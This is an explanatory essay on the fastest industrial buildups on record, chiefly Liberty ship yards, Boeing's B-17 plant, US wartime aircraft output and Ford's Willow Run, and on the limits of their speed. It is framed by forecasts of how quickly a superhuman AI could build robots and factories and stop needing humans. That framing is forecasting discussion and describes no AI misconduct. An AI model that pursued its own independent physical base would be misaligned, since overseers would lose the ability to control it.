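# The Fastest Industrial Buildups on Record and What Limited Their Speed

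## What counts as a fast industrial buildup, and how is its speed measured?

An industrial buildup is a deliberate, rapid increase in the capacity to make physical goods, such as the American production of ships and aircraft in the Second World War or China's recent expansion of electric-car manufacturing. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun asking how soon an actor that could out-think every human organisation could turn its plans into ships, chips or machines. No such actor has existed, but the best-documented buildups are relevant because even governments and companies with nearly unlimited money and excellent engineers had to wait for their plans to become physical goods.

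Estimates of how fast AI could drive an industrial buildup differ widely. An "industrial explosion" is the growth that would follow once automated factories build more automated factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, estimates that robots under AI direction could at first double in number in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also uses a first doubling time of about a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics expect the change to take decades, partly because of the time needed to build factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee differ by some forty years on when AI could sustain its own physical base. Estimates vary partly because there are several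 correct ways to measure how long the same factory took to build.

### Five clocks

The design and permitting stage runs from the first proposal to the right to start work. Build time runs from breaking ground to a finished plant. Lead time is the wait between ordering a piece of equipment and receiving it. The ramp is the period between a plant's first product and its planned rate of output. Analysts measure the growth of a whole industry's output differently, usually as a yearly multiplier or a doubling time.

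Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which made the B-17 heavy bomber, shows how much these measures can differ. The dates come from Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, which draws largely on a postwar Army Air Forces report. Boeing began a large extension in May 1940 and started to occupy it six months later. The War Department ordered 512 bombers of a new version in July 1940, and Boeing delivered the first five in September 1941. The plant had a planned capacity of 75 bombers a month and reached 100 a month in July 1942, so the ramp in the strict sense took less than ten months. Output kept rising until March 1944, when the plant delivered 362. The basic design dated from 1935. The B-17 programme therefore took six months from the start of construction to first occupancy, fourteen months from order to first delivery, just under four years from the start of construction to peak output,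 or nearly nine years from the basic design to peak output.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares industries' yearly growth before and after sudden surges in demand. American fighter-plane output went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold, so its doubling time fell from about three years to about eight months. Synthetic rubber went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still needed four years to rise from near zero, which the yearly rate alone doesn't show.

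Growth rates also favor small industries, which need to add fewer units to double their output. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid robot makers produced about 16,000 units in 2025 and were doubling output every six months, while robotic arm makers produced about 570,000 and were doubling every eight years. On those trends, the arm makers added roughly 46,000 units to their yearly output and the humanoid makers about 12,000. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend probably anomalous, since most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing.

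### Latency and rate

The speed of a buildup can be measured by latency, the time one unit takes from start to finish, or by rate, the number of units finished per day or month. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that sixteen American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard wartime cargo vessel, over four years. That is an average of one ship every thirteen hours. Even in late 1943, when the yards had become very quick, each ship took about thirty days from keel laying to delivery, but the yards were building many ships at once.

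A short formula, known as Little's law, connects the two quantities:

work in progress = rate × time

In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) give the example of a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 on the floor on average, so each wafer spends an average of 45 days in the plant. If the owner builds an identical factory next door, the two finish 2,000 wafers a day, but each wafer still takes 45 days. Spending can raise the rate of output in this way far more readily than it can reduce latency, the time each unit takes. The difference matters most where one round of work has to end before the next can begin, as when engineers must test finished chips before correcting a design, or when a factory makes the machines for its successor.

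But shorter latency can raise the rate, as it did at Boeing. Once B-17s filled the floor of Plant No. 2, the company could deliver more aircraft only by moving each one through faster. Mishina finds that the average time in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.88 months in 1943 and 0.48 months in 1944. With the same amount of work in progress, that change alone would triple output.

Little's law must be applied carefully during a ramp-up. Little and Graves require that the amount of unfinished work be about the same at the start and end of the period, and that its average age not drift. A new plant meets neither condition, because unfinished work accumulates for weeks before any product leaves.

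### The learning curve

Units also become cheaper as a factory makes more of them. The usual formula is

cost of unit n = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

where n counts every unit made so far and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output saves 20 per cent. Then 2^(−b) = 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the 1,024th, ten doublings along, about 10,700.

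The formula does not include time. A plant that makes 100 aircraft a month reaches the 1,024th in about ten months, but needs another ten for the next doubling and twenty for the one after that, so at a steady rate of output, costs fall more and more slowly. The result also depends heavily on the assumed percentage. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, uses 20 per cent, the figure for solar energy, and notes estimates of 5 to 40 per cent in other industries. Over ten doublings, 5 per cent leaves the cost at 60 per cent of its starting level, and 40 per cent leaves it at less than one per cent. A "20 per cent curve" can also refer either to the cost of the latest unit or to the average cost of all units so far. The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright, who published the relation in 1936, used the average, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* points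 out, and on that reading the 1,024th aircraft would take only about 7,300 hours.

It is harder to establish whether experience causes the savings. B-17 labour fell from 142,837 hours per airframe in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, and a simple fit gives a saving of 27.9 per cent per doubling of cumulative output. Mishina doubts that practice on the shop floor explains the fall, because most of the skilled men had enlisted or become supervisors, and recent recruits set the plant's records. When Boeing cut production back, hours rose again to 21,357 by December 1944. A curve based on cumulative output cannot reproduce that rise, because cumulative output never falls. Mishina points instead to the production system, in which better tooling made parts more interchangeable and so reduced rework at assembly.

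*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) examined hundreds of American war products and did not find Boeing's reversal to be general. Hours per unit on one Ford armoured car, for instance, kept falling after monthly output had dropped. The paper attributes about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend independent of output, with large differences between products. If that split is right, doubling output sooner would bring forward only about half of the savings. The time trend is a statistical catch-all, and it is unclear from the data how much of it better engineering could have sped up.

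### Critical path, crashing and conversion

Suppose a factory owner starts construction and orders the machines on the same day. The building shell takes 12 months, the machines arrive after 18 months, and the ramp to full output then takes 9 months. If installation takes no time, the factory reaches full output after 18 + 9 = 27 months.

If the owner pays heavily to cut the time for building the shell in half, to 6 months, full output still comes after 27 months. The building stands empty for a year instead of six months.

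The machine order and the ramp form the critical path here, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that this path sets the earliest completion date. The shell has six months of "float", meaning it can slip that far without delaying full output. If the machine maker can deliver in 12 months, the owner gains six months, but even faster delivery gains nothing more unless the builders also finish the shell sooner. Ordering the machines only when the shell is complete would be the worst mistake, because full output would then take 39 months.

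The technique was developed at the chemical company du Pont in the late 1950s. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) describes a test on a $10 million chemical plant with 393 construction jobs and 156 constraints from designs and deliveries. Only seven deliveries were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had missed three of them. The computed schedule was projected to save two months at no extra cost, and another two for one per cent more in variable direct cost, since only about a tenth of the jobs needed expediting. Du Pont did not run the site by this schedule, so these savings are estimates, but they suggest that ordinary projects contain slack that a better planner could find at little cost.

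Crashing means paying more to finish a project sooner, by using extra shifts, crews, equipment or parallel work. Kelley and Walker give every job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take however much is spent. A job may have room for only five workers even if ten are available. Costs also rise as the schedule shortens, because jobs that once had float become critical and the owner has to pay to speed those up too. A shortage of skilled workers can also limit speed. In one case the plan required 27 mechanics but the company had 8, and spreading out the work lengthened the critical path by about 20 per cent. According to GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*, crashing may also lower quality, especially where the extra workers have less experience.

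Conversion, which means switching an existing plant to a new product, avoids the time needed to construct a building. Denain and Rivière estimate that an American car plant can retool fully in 6 to 10 months, compared with two years or more for a new factory in most Western countries. They see less advantage in China, where a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months and can take as few as 6. AI 2027 bases its robot economy on wartime conversion, sped up by superintelligent managers, and Todd also reasons from the car companies that switched to making tanks and planes.

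A converted plant still needs new tools and parts. When Boeing redesigned the B-17, about three quarters of the tools became obsolete in a plant already building the bomber, and mass production required some 70,000 dies and jigs. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present supply of precision reducers, the gear units in robot joints, would support only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, no matter how many car plants were converted.

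### How speed records mislead

Shipyard records usually start at keel laying. Thompson describes how Liberty yards built large sections in a prefabrication area, then moved them to the slipway and welded them together there. The fall in recorded build time from more than six months to thirty days therefore reflects both faster work and work done before the keel was laid. The measure was useful to yard managers because slipways were scarce and a new keel was usually laid within a day of a launch, but it is a poor guide to how long a ship takes from the first cut of steel. This is especially true of showpieces such as the Robert E. Peary, a Liberty ship launched less than five days after its keel was laid.

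Faster output can also hide changes in the product and the equipment used to make it. Thompson (2001) found that part of the measured productivity gain in shipyards came from lower quality, and that estimates of learning changed once he accounted for the yards' investment in equipment.

Opening dates are also a weak measure of speed, because output still has to ramp up afterward. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, but trial production is only the start of that ramp. RoboFab, the humanoid robot factory of the American company Agility, has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year, while Denain and Rivière put its current output at 150 to 500. Counting the target as existing capacity overstates present production at least twentyfold.

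The record is also selective, because projects that are cancelled or spread slowly are less likely to appear in it. Du Pont's second test of critical-path scheduling, on a $2 million project, never produced a completion date because a recession shelved the work. Forethought supports its estimates partly with solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all of which doubled about every two years while demand was strong. Lee's counterexample is the sidewalk delivery robot. He thought it worked well and was about to spread everywhere, but six years later the robots were still far from everywhere, though their maker had grown a great deal. Record cases are useful evidence of what is physically possible, but statistical studies of build times across ordinary projects are a safer guide to what a builder should expect.

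## How did American shipyards cut a cargo ship from eight months to six weeks?

Bethlehem Steel's Fairfield yard in Baltimore took eight months to build the first Liberty ship, the Patrick Henry. According to Bourneuf's *Workhorse of the Fleet* (2008), the yard laid the keel on 30 April 1941, launched the ship on 27 September and delivered it on 30 December. By the last third of 1943, the average Liberty ship took 41 or 42 days from keel to delivery, according to the Naval Gazing blog post *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021).

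The industry also grew over the same period. American yards delivered 28 merchant ships of all types in 1939, 99 in 1941 and 1,896 in 1943, according to Quivik's *Kaiser's Richmond Shipyards* (2004). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) shows that employment in all shipyards, including naval ones, rose from 168,000 in June 1940 to a peak of 1.72 million in December 1943. With growth that fast, most of the workers can't have built a ship before.

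### A plain ship with an old engine

The design was British. In September 1940 Britain sent a mission to North America to order 60 plain cargo steamers. Admiral Emory Land, chairman of the US Maritime Commission, the federal agency for merchant shipping, advised President Roosevelt in memos that Bourneuf reprints. Land expected the first plain ship, with a speed of about 10 knots, after 11 months, and then 100 a year from 27 slipways, the sloping berths where hulls are built. The Commission's own standard ship could make 15 or 16 knots, but he expected the first after 15 months and then only 50 a year from 25 slipways. He wanted the standard ship for the American fleet and would accept the plain one only if compelled. In January 1941, with shipping desperately short, Roosevelt announced 200 emergency ships of the plain type.

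Land's deputy, Admiral Vickery, favoured the British hull even though the Commission's designers had drawn an alternative with fewer curved plates that would have been easier to build. A firm of naval architects was already redrawing the British plans for American yards, sailors had experience with that type of hull, and bending its frames seemed to require little extra work. In effect, the Commission accepted slightly more labour on every ship to avoid waiting for new drawings.

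The Liberty ship's engine was already out of date. Modern ships used steam turbines, which spin too fast to drive a propeller directly and so need large, precisely cut reduction gears. The Liberty ship had a triple-expansion engine, in which steam pushes pistons in three cylinders one after another and turns the propeller shaft without gears. When a newspaper complained in July 1941 that such slow ships would be ideal targets, a Commission official explained the choice of engine in an internal report. Turbine and gear makers, the official wrote, could not meet even the needs of the Navy and the Commission's faster ships through 1943, and planned plant expansions would only keep up with those customers' growing demands.

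The old engine had some advantages. Many seagoing engineers already knew how to run it, and every manufacturer built it to the same dimensions. Mechanics could take pistons from a damaged ship's West Coast engine and fit them in an East Coast engine without machining.

Standardisation went well beyond the engine room. One yard, Newport News, drew the full-size lines of the hull once for all the yards. The American Bureau of Shipping, which approved the plans, had the designers cut the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27, so that steel was easier to order. The first specification also left out a gyrocompass, fire detectors and mechanical ventilation, although the Commission later restored some of this equipment.

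### Unfinished yards and prefabricated hulls

The Commission signed its first contract on 14 March 1941, less than seven weeks before the first keel. That was possible only because the builders started ships before their yards were finished. Henry Kaiser's group of dam builders had gone into shipbuilding at Richmond, California. According to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*, the first British freighter there began to take shape three months after crews started driving piles into the mud, and the builders kept altering the yard as they learned the work. Construction of Marinship, a later yard across the bay, began on 28 March 1942. The yard laid a keel on 27 June and launched the ship on 26 September.

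Quivik describes the traditional method, in which workers brought parts to the slipway one at a time. They held each part against the growing hull, marked it, took it back to the shop for cutting and shaping, tried it again and riveted it in place. Only so many people could work on one hull at once, and the hull occupied the slipway throughout.

Prefabrication moved most of this work to assembly floors between the workshops and the slipways. Planners wanted each section to be so complete that crews only had to join its edges. Welding is easier when the welder looks down at the seam, so crews welded one side, turned the section over and then welded the other. The deckhouses arrived on the ship with much of their wiring, plumbing and painting already done.

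Bridge builders and some First World War shipyards had used the same idea, but Kaiser's people had the space for it. Established yards had rarely received orders for many identical ships and had not set aside room for large sections, whereas the newcomers designed their yards around these sections. The best-equipped yards also had cranes that could lift 80 tons, compared with the more usual 20.

Repetition let shipyards divide the work into jobs a novice could learn. Welding took less training than riveting, and a worker could do the same few welds on ship after ship. At Richmond, pipefitters assembled the engine-room piping inside a full-size mock-up with a wooden engine. Each crew handled one system, such as fuel oil or bilge water. They then marked the pipes, took them apart and reassembled them in the ship. No two hulls were quite identical, so the pipefitters welded the flange at one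 end of each pipe only lightly until they had tried the fit. Other crews bent frames in batches, and in March 1943 one Richmond yard had shaped frames in storage for fifteen hulls.

Newspapers often called this assembly-line production, but Quivik thinks the term is wrong because the hull stayed in place. The exception was a yard in New Orleans, where the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins planned to move hulls past a series of stations on four parallel lines. The Commission gave the plan only a 50 per cent chance of working as promised, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), and cancelled the yard in July 1942.

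### How fast the time came down

The new methods took time to speed up construction. Deliveries were still behind schedule in April 1942. Ships delivered in May had taken an average of 151 days from keel laying, and those delivered in June had taken 118. Early ships from new yards raised the June average, while Oregon Shipbuilding, Kaiser's yard in Portland, was down to 54 days and Richmond No. 1 to 69.

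The time a yard took to build a ship depended more on how many it had already built than on the calendar date. The averages below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, cover the nine yards that had delivered at least 100 Liberty ships by October 1944. Only four of them had reached 200, so the last two rows cover fewer yards.

| Ships, in order of delivery at each yard | Days from keel to delivery | Hours of labour per ship |
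|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | 205 | 1,067,000 |
| 41st to 50th | 59 | 663,000 |
| 91st to 100th | 51 | 540,000 |
| 191st to 200th | 32 | 396,000 |
| 291st to 300th | 36 | 384,000 |

Most of the fall in build time came within the first fifty ships, while labour hours kept falling for much longer. Build time rose slightly at the end, probably because yards were switching to other types of ship.

Yards that delivered fewer than 100 ships, most of them later entrants, needed 1,621,000 labor hours for each of their first ten ships, 50% more than the big yards had needed for theirs. The design was the same and the methods were no secret, so each new yard evidently had to work out much of the process for itself. Across all 2,404 ships in the data, the average ship took 62 days and 604,000 labor hours.

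These times run from the laying of the keel, so they leave out earlier fabrication. For 1943 as a whole, Naval Gazing gives an average of about 85 days from the start of assembly to delivery: 35 days of fabrication, 40 on the slipway and 10 of fitting out at a dock.

### The slipway calculation

While slipways were scarce, a yard's output depended on how long each ship occupied one. Little's law gives the result directly:

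ships per month = number of slipways × 30 ÷ days each ship spends on a slipway

For a yard with eleven slipways, always full, the calculation comes out as follows.

| Days on the slipway | Ships per slipway per year | Ships per month from 11 slipways |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (the Patrick Henry) | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 60 (the Commission's target in January 1942) | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 17 (Oregon's pace in mid-1943) | 21.5 | 19.4 |

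A yard building at the target pace of 60 days would have needed 39 slipways to match what eleven could produce at Oregon's pace. Prefabrication was in effect a substitute for building more yards. Land had already told Roosevelt in December 1940 that the number of slipways mattered less than it used to, because welding would shorten the time a ship spent on one.

Across the whole programme, the yards delivered about 3.4 Liberty ships a day in 1943, and each took 85 days to build, so by the same law about 290 must have been under construction at any time. About 136 of these were on slipways, and nearly 120 existed only as sections in the shops and on the assembly floors. These numbers are approximate because output was still growing for part of the year.

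### The Robert E. Peary

Kaiser's Richmond No. 2 yard pushed prefabrication to its limit in November 1942 with Hull No. 440, the Robert E. Peary. Workers laid the keel at one minute past midnight on 8 November and launched the ship 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes later, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days, 15 hours*, a merchant marine history page. Rickard's *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched* (2025) puts delivery at 7 days, 14 hours and 32 minutes after keel laying. A news item from Richmond in the Grey River Argus' *War Items* (1942) reported that the ship was 70 per cent complete after 48 hours, and that so many workers wanted to watch that the yard asked them to stay away when off shift.

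By then crews had done most of the work. Quivik draws on an internal report that Kaiser's organisation wrote the following month. The yard had combined hundreds of parts into 97 units before the keel was laid. Crews had welded about 152,000 feet on these units, leaving 57,000 feet for the slipway, so nearly three quarters of the welding fell outside the recorded time. They had also driven 80 per cent of the rivets and installed most of the hatches and deck piping. The yard installed the deck in seven pieces instead of the previous twenty-three, and the double bottom in five instead of about a dozen, the heaviest weighing 110 tons.

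No yard could have kept this up. At one launch every 4.6 days per slipway, the eleven-slipway yard in the calculation above would launch about 71 ships a month, more than two thirds of what all the Liberty yards together averaged in 1943. Its shops and assembly floors would have had to finish sections at the same rate, and steel mills would have had to supply the steel. The Peary's yard was quick because it had already accumulated a ship's worth of sections and then put exceptional effort into joining them.

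Richmond dropped some of the methods afterwards. Kaiser's organisation maintained that the exercise had helped raise speed and efficiency generally. This is plausible, but the claim comes from the company that staged the exercise. The ship was sound enough. It sailed for the Pacific on 22 November, carried men and equipment to Omaha Beach in June 1944 and lasted until breakers in Baltimore scrapped it in 1963.

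### Was it learning?

Labour productivity on Liberty ships more than doubled between December 1941 and December 1944. By comparison, output per hour in the American economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year over the long run. Allan Searle, in 1945, and Leonard Rapping, in 1965, credited the gains largely to learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve with practice. For decades economists used the Liberty ship as a standard example of learning by doing.

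The hours in the table above fit the usual learning curve. Between the first ten ships and ships 91 to 100, they fell by about 15 per cent with each doubling of a yard's cumulative output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considered experience one of the most important factors in the decline.

But yards with equal experience still differed widely in the labor they needed per ship. The Bureau identified yards only by letter, though some can be recognized by their ship counts. Bethlehem-Fairfield needed 485,000 labor hours for each of its 291st to 300th ships, while another yard, almost certainly Richmond No. 2, needed 275,000. Richmond had its assembly floors beside the slipways and welded its hulls, while Bethlehem's fabricating plant was two miles from the water and its hulls had riveted seams. Differences between yards were already visible in 1942. A wartime memo, *Relative Efficiency of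 Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, compared the nine yards that had received contracts in the spring of 1941. One group had completed 90 to 100 per cent of the work and the other 54 to 71 per cent.

Thompson used archival records that earlier researchers had not, starting with those for Calship, the large yard in Los Angeles. There he applied growth accounting, in which the researcher measures how much equipment per worker increased, estimates how much extra output that would normally bring, does the same for other measurable changes, and treats only the remainder as possible learning. In an invented example, if equipment per worker triples and output per worker rises with the 0.3 power of equipment per worker, the added equipment alone raises output per worker by 39 per cent (3^0.3 ≈ 1.39). A researcher who assumes that equipment stayed fixed will attribute that 39 per cent to learning.

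The Liberty yards were still adding cranes and shops while crews worked on the early ships. Equipment and cumulative output therefore rose together, which makes their effects on productivity easy to confuse. At Calship, Thompson found that added capital, lower quality, new production methods and changes in capacity use together accounted for nearly all the growth in output per worker.

Thompson's later conclusion, that such factors explain part of the gain, seems safer. "New production methods" is an awkward category because crews and draughtsmen at Richmond worked out how to build ever larger sections by trying it, which many people would call learning. There is also some direct evidence that shop-floor workers improved production. The Maritime Commission paid workers for useful suggestions from August 1942, and by the end of 1944 it had recorded more than 3,000, with an estimated saving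 of 31 million hours. One was a pipe-cutting die with two edges, which saved 432 hours a ship. Yet 31 million hours is only about 2 per cent of the labour that went into the Liberty ships in the Bureau's data, and the scheme covered other ships as well. Informal improvements, which nobody counted, must have saved more.

Shipbuilding was also an unusually favourable case. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, an article in the *Economic History Review*, reports that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944. If wartime practice alone made factories more productive, it should have risen.

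### Cracked hulls

Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. At Calship, this probability was higher when output per worker was higher.

A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but in a welded hull it can continue through the seam. The Schenectady, a tanker from the same group of builders as the Liberty ships, broke in half in calm weather before its first voyage. Naval Gazing says two Liberty ships sank after structural failures in heavy weather, while a House subcommittee quoted by the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number lost at five. Either figure is far smaller than the losses to submarines, so the risk of welding was probably worth taking at the time.

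Naval Gazing blames the cracks mainly on design features that encouraged them to start, together with poor welding, and reports that small design changes essentially cured the problem. But Thompson found that fractures became more likely as a yard's output per worker rose, and a design flaw alone cannot explain that pattern because all the yards used the same design. Hurried welding by workers with little training is a more natural explanation, though its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of differences in steel and in the weather the ships met.

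### After the slipways

By the middle of 1942 the Commission had more slipway capacity than it could use. It had planned for each slipway to produce six ships a year, and the best yards were already exceeding that. In June Roosevelt asked for another 3.4 million tons of shipping in 1943. The yards could probably have assembled the ships, but there was not enough steel. After a long argument with the Navy and the War Production Board, the Commission kept its existing target of 24 million tons for 1942 and 1943 together, so the Higgins yard was no longer needed. Several other yards switched to building landing ships and escort carriers, according to Naval Gazing.

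Steel became the limit because the ships needed so much of it. *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, a page by the operators of the surviving ship SS John W. Brown, lists 2,725 tons of plate and 700 tons of beams and other shapes for each Liberty ship. At 3.4 ships a day, the Liberty programme used more than 9,000 tons of plate daily, or about 3.4 million tons a year. Tank and warship builders wanted steel as well, and faster welding could not ease the shortage. In 1940, before the Commission had ordered any Liberty ships, Land had listed boiler plate, steel shapes, forgings, castings and machine tools as probable bottlenecks.

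Engines were the other constraint. Choosing an old type of engine meant that more firms could make it, but a yard that launched a hull every day or two needed an engine just as often. The British had ordered 60 engines for their own shipbuilding programme. A member of their mission later recalled that 30 of these went into Liberty ships instead, so that the American yards could finish those ships without delay.

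## How long did it take the United States to turn money into military aircraft?

On 16 May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American factories had delivered about 2,100 in 1939. Yearly output first passed his goal in 1943, and monthly deliveries peaked at 9,113 in March 1944, nearly four years after the speech. The figures below come from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army's air arm.

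| Year | Military aircraft | Airframe weight, million pounds | Growth in weight | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | about 6,000 | 24.6 | | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90.5 | 3.7-fold | 313 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 314.8 | 3.5-fold | 2,576 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 758.8 | 2.4-fold | 9,485 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101.1 | 1.5-fold | 16,045 |

Weight is a better measure than the number of planes, because the average plane roughly tripled in weight between the start of 1941 and the end of 1944. Total airframe weight rose 45-fold in four years, doubling about every nine months.

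The new factories contributed almost nothing to the early growth in production. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, no combat-aircraft plant authorised after June 1940 had finished a plane, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. None of these plants reached full production before 1943. Until then, most aircraft came from older plants with large extensions, twelve of which produced more than half of all airframe weight between 1940 and 1944.

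### A summer without contracts

The first delay was legal. On 28 June 1940 Congress lowered the maximum profit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with surplus factories, which the tax law let them write off only over sixteen to twenty years. Seven weeks after Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them.

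Congress replaced the profit limit with an excess-profits tax in early October and allowed companies to write off new plants over five years. Officials had been ready to negotiate in mid-June, so the dispute held up contracts for almost four months. It probably delayed the factories less, because in August the War Department let companies order jigs, dies and other production equipment, which cost more than the buildings, before they signed contracts.

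Foreign money also gave the industry a head start. Britain and France had been ordering American planes since 1938 and paying for plant extensions. Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that these orders brought peak production forward by as much as a year, so counting from May 1940 makes the buildup look faster than it was.

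### Thirty-one months for a new plant

The official history also gives average times from the start of a project to full output.

| Project | Months to full output |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switching a working plant to another type of aircraft | 28 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine plant to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expanding an aircraft plant already in production | 21 |

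A new assembly plant needed 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane and another 13 to reach its planned rate. Converting a car-engine plant was no faster than building a new engine plant, because the special machinery took as long to make as the factory took to build. Of the money for plants that the Army's air arm oversaw, 61 per cent went to machinery and equipment and 35 per cent to buildings. Shortages of machine tools delayed almost every major manufacturer at some point before 1943.

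Four bomber assembly plants in the Midwest and South took longer than average. Roosevelt approved a plan for two plants in November 1940, but planners then found that two could not reach the intended output and doubled the number to four. The companies signed construction contracts in February and March 1941. In December 1942 the plants were running at most at 20 per cent of capacity, and managers did not expect full operation until late 1943.

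As production grew, aircraft companies had to find workers and suppliers. The industry's workforce grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. As in the shipyards, simpler tasks let companies hire unskilled workers, but so many soon left that in 1942 companies had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to the workforce. Subcontractors eventually made about 30 per cent of airframes by weight. Many small firms had preferred civilian work until 1941, however, and the large aircraft companies worried about training future competitors.

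Car factories were the obvious place to build more aircraft. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed using their idle capacity to build 500 fighters a day. The car companies replied that only 10 to 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions. In June 1942, less than five months after the government stopped passenger-car production, 66 per cent of the companies' machine tools were doing war work. Reuther's plan would have produced far too many fighters, of designs that soon went out of date, but he was closer than the companies about how much of their equipment could be converted. Much of the delay in converting it was a choice, because no car company would give up its place in the market unless its rivals did too.

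Production also depended on having designs ready. Five major combat planes begun between 1939 and January 1941 took an average of about three years to go from the start of design to the 500th delivery. Earlier designs, excluding the B-17, had taken about fifteen months longer. The official history compares twelve major combat planes, and none of their designs was begun after Pearl Harbor.

### Willow Run

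Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft like cars. Ford was originally going to supply other companies with 100 "knock-down" sets a month, nearly complete kits of parts from which they would assemble B-24 heavy bombers. During 1941 the government raised this to 150 sets and 200 finished bombers a month, and roughly tripled the planned size of the plant.

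Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, five weeks after its first contract, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. Steel for the roof arrived two weeks later and production started in November, according to Sherman's local newspaper history. The first Ford-built B-24 left the line within 14 months of ground-breaking, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*, though deliveries in the official history start only in September 1942. A year after that, Army officials were so worried about the schedule that they seriously suggested a government takeover.

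The Willow Run plant reached its promised rate of one bomber an hour in April 1944, three years after ground-breaking. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts that month's output at 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, while the official history gives a lower peak of 428, in August. The hourly rate counts only the time worked, which was two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Averaged over every hour of the month, even 453 aircraft meant one about every 95 minutes.

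Ford was slower than most aircraft companies partly because it set up a complete assembly line from the beginning. The established firms had started with hand methods and could deliver planes while they improved their tooling. Ford's bomber had 1,225,000 parts and required more than 30,000 metal-stamping dies, the number needed for eight or nine changes of car model. Nine hundred people worked seven days a week to design the critical tools.

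The Army issued eight design changes to the bomber between September 1940 and December 1941, and later changes sometimes stopped production. Every change could require new tools and a rearranged line. Ford had also chosen hard steel dies over softer metal ones, which were thought to be gentler on aluminium. The steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, but were presumably harder to alter. When Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wartime waste, visited in 1942 and 1943, Ford's managers blamed the design changes, but he was unimpressed. Ford's inexperience also contributed to the delays, since it needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected.

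With its line working, Willow Run produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes in 1944, more than any other American plant and over half as much as the whole German industry. But about four fifths of its 6,791 finished bombers came in 1944 and 1945. In September 1944 Ford was planning to build 650 a month when the government cut the order sharply, because it needed the newer B-29 for the war against Japan.

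### The price of a fixed design

Combat units in different places needed different guns, armour, radios and fuel tanks, and their needs changed quickly. Factories could not make every change without stopping their lines, so the Army had them build a standard plane and send it to a modification centre, where mechanics adapted it before it went overseas.

The first centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942, and twelve were working by July. Airlines ran many of them in their maintenance shops because the aircraft companies were too busy. A plane could need anywhere from a dozen to several hundred hours of work. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, about 3 per cent of the number working for the main aircraft, engine and propeller contractors. The Army's own repair depots did a great deal more, including two large bases in Europe with some 28,000 men. Even so,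 the effort seems reasonable given that it kept the production lines moving. *The Production Record* concludes that before 1944 the Army could not have reduced the burden substantially without unacceptable delays in production.

Delivery figures therefore include planes that were not yet ready to fight. They are also a poor measure of whether the Army could keep planes flying. In 1939 the Army spent its available money on complete aircraft, expecting funds for spare parts to follow soon. Those funds took more than a year to arrive, and by the summer of 1941 the Army was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts.

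### Managers or materials?

Aircraft deliveries were behind schedule in early 1943. Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, told Roosevelt in March that the main cause was poor management, but the Army's air arm blamed shortages of materials, especially aluminium.

A later study quoted in the official history supports Wilson. It concludes that one of the main limits on the speed of the buildup was the time aircraft companies needed to add managers and get them working together effectively. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. Many of their branch plants were hundreds of miles from head office and needed their own managers.

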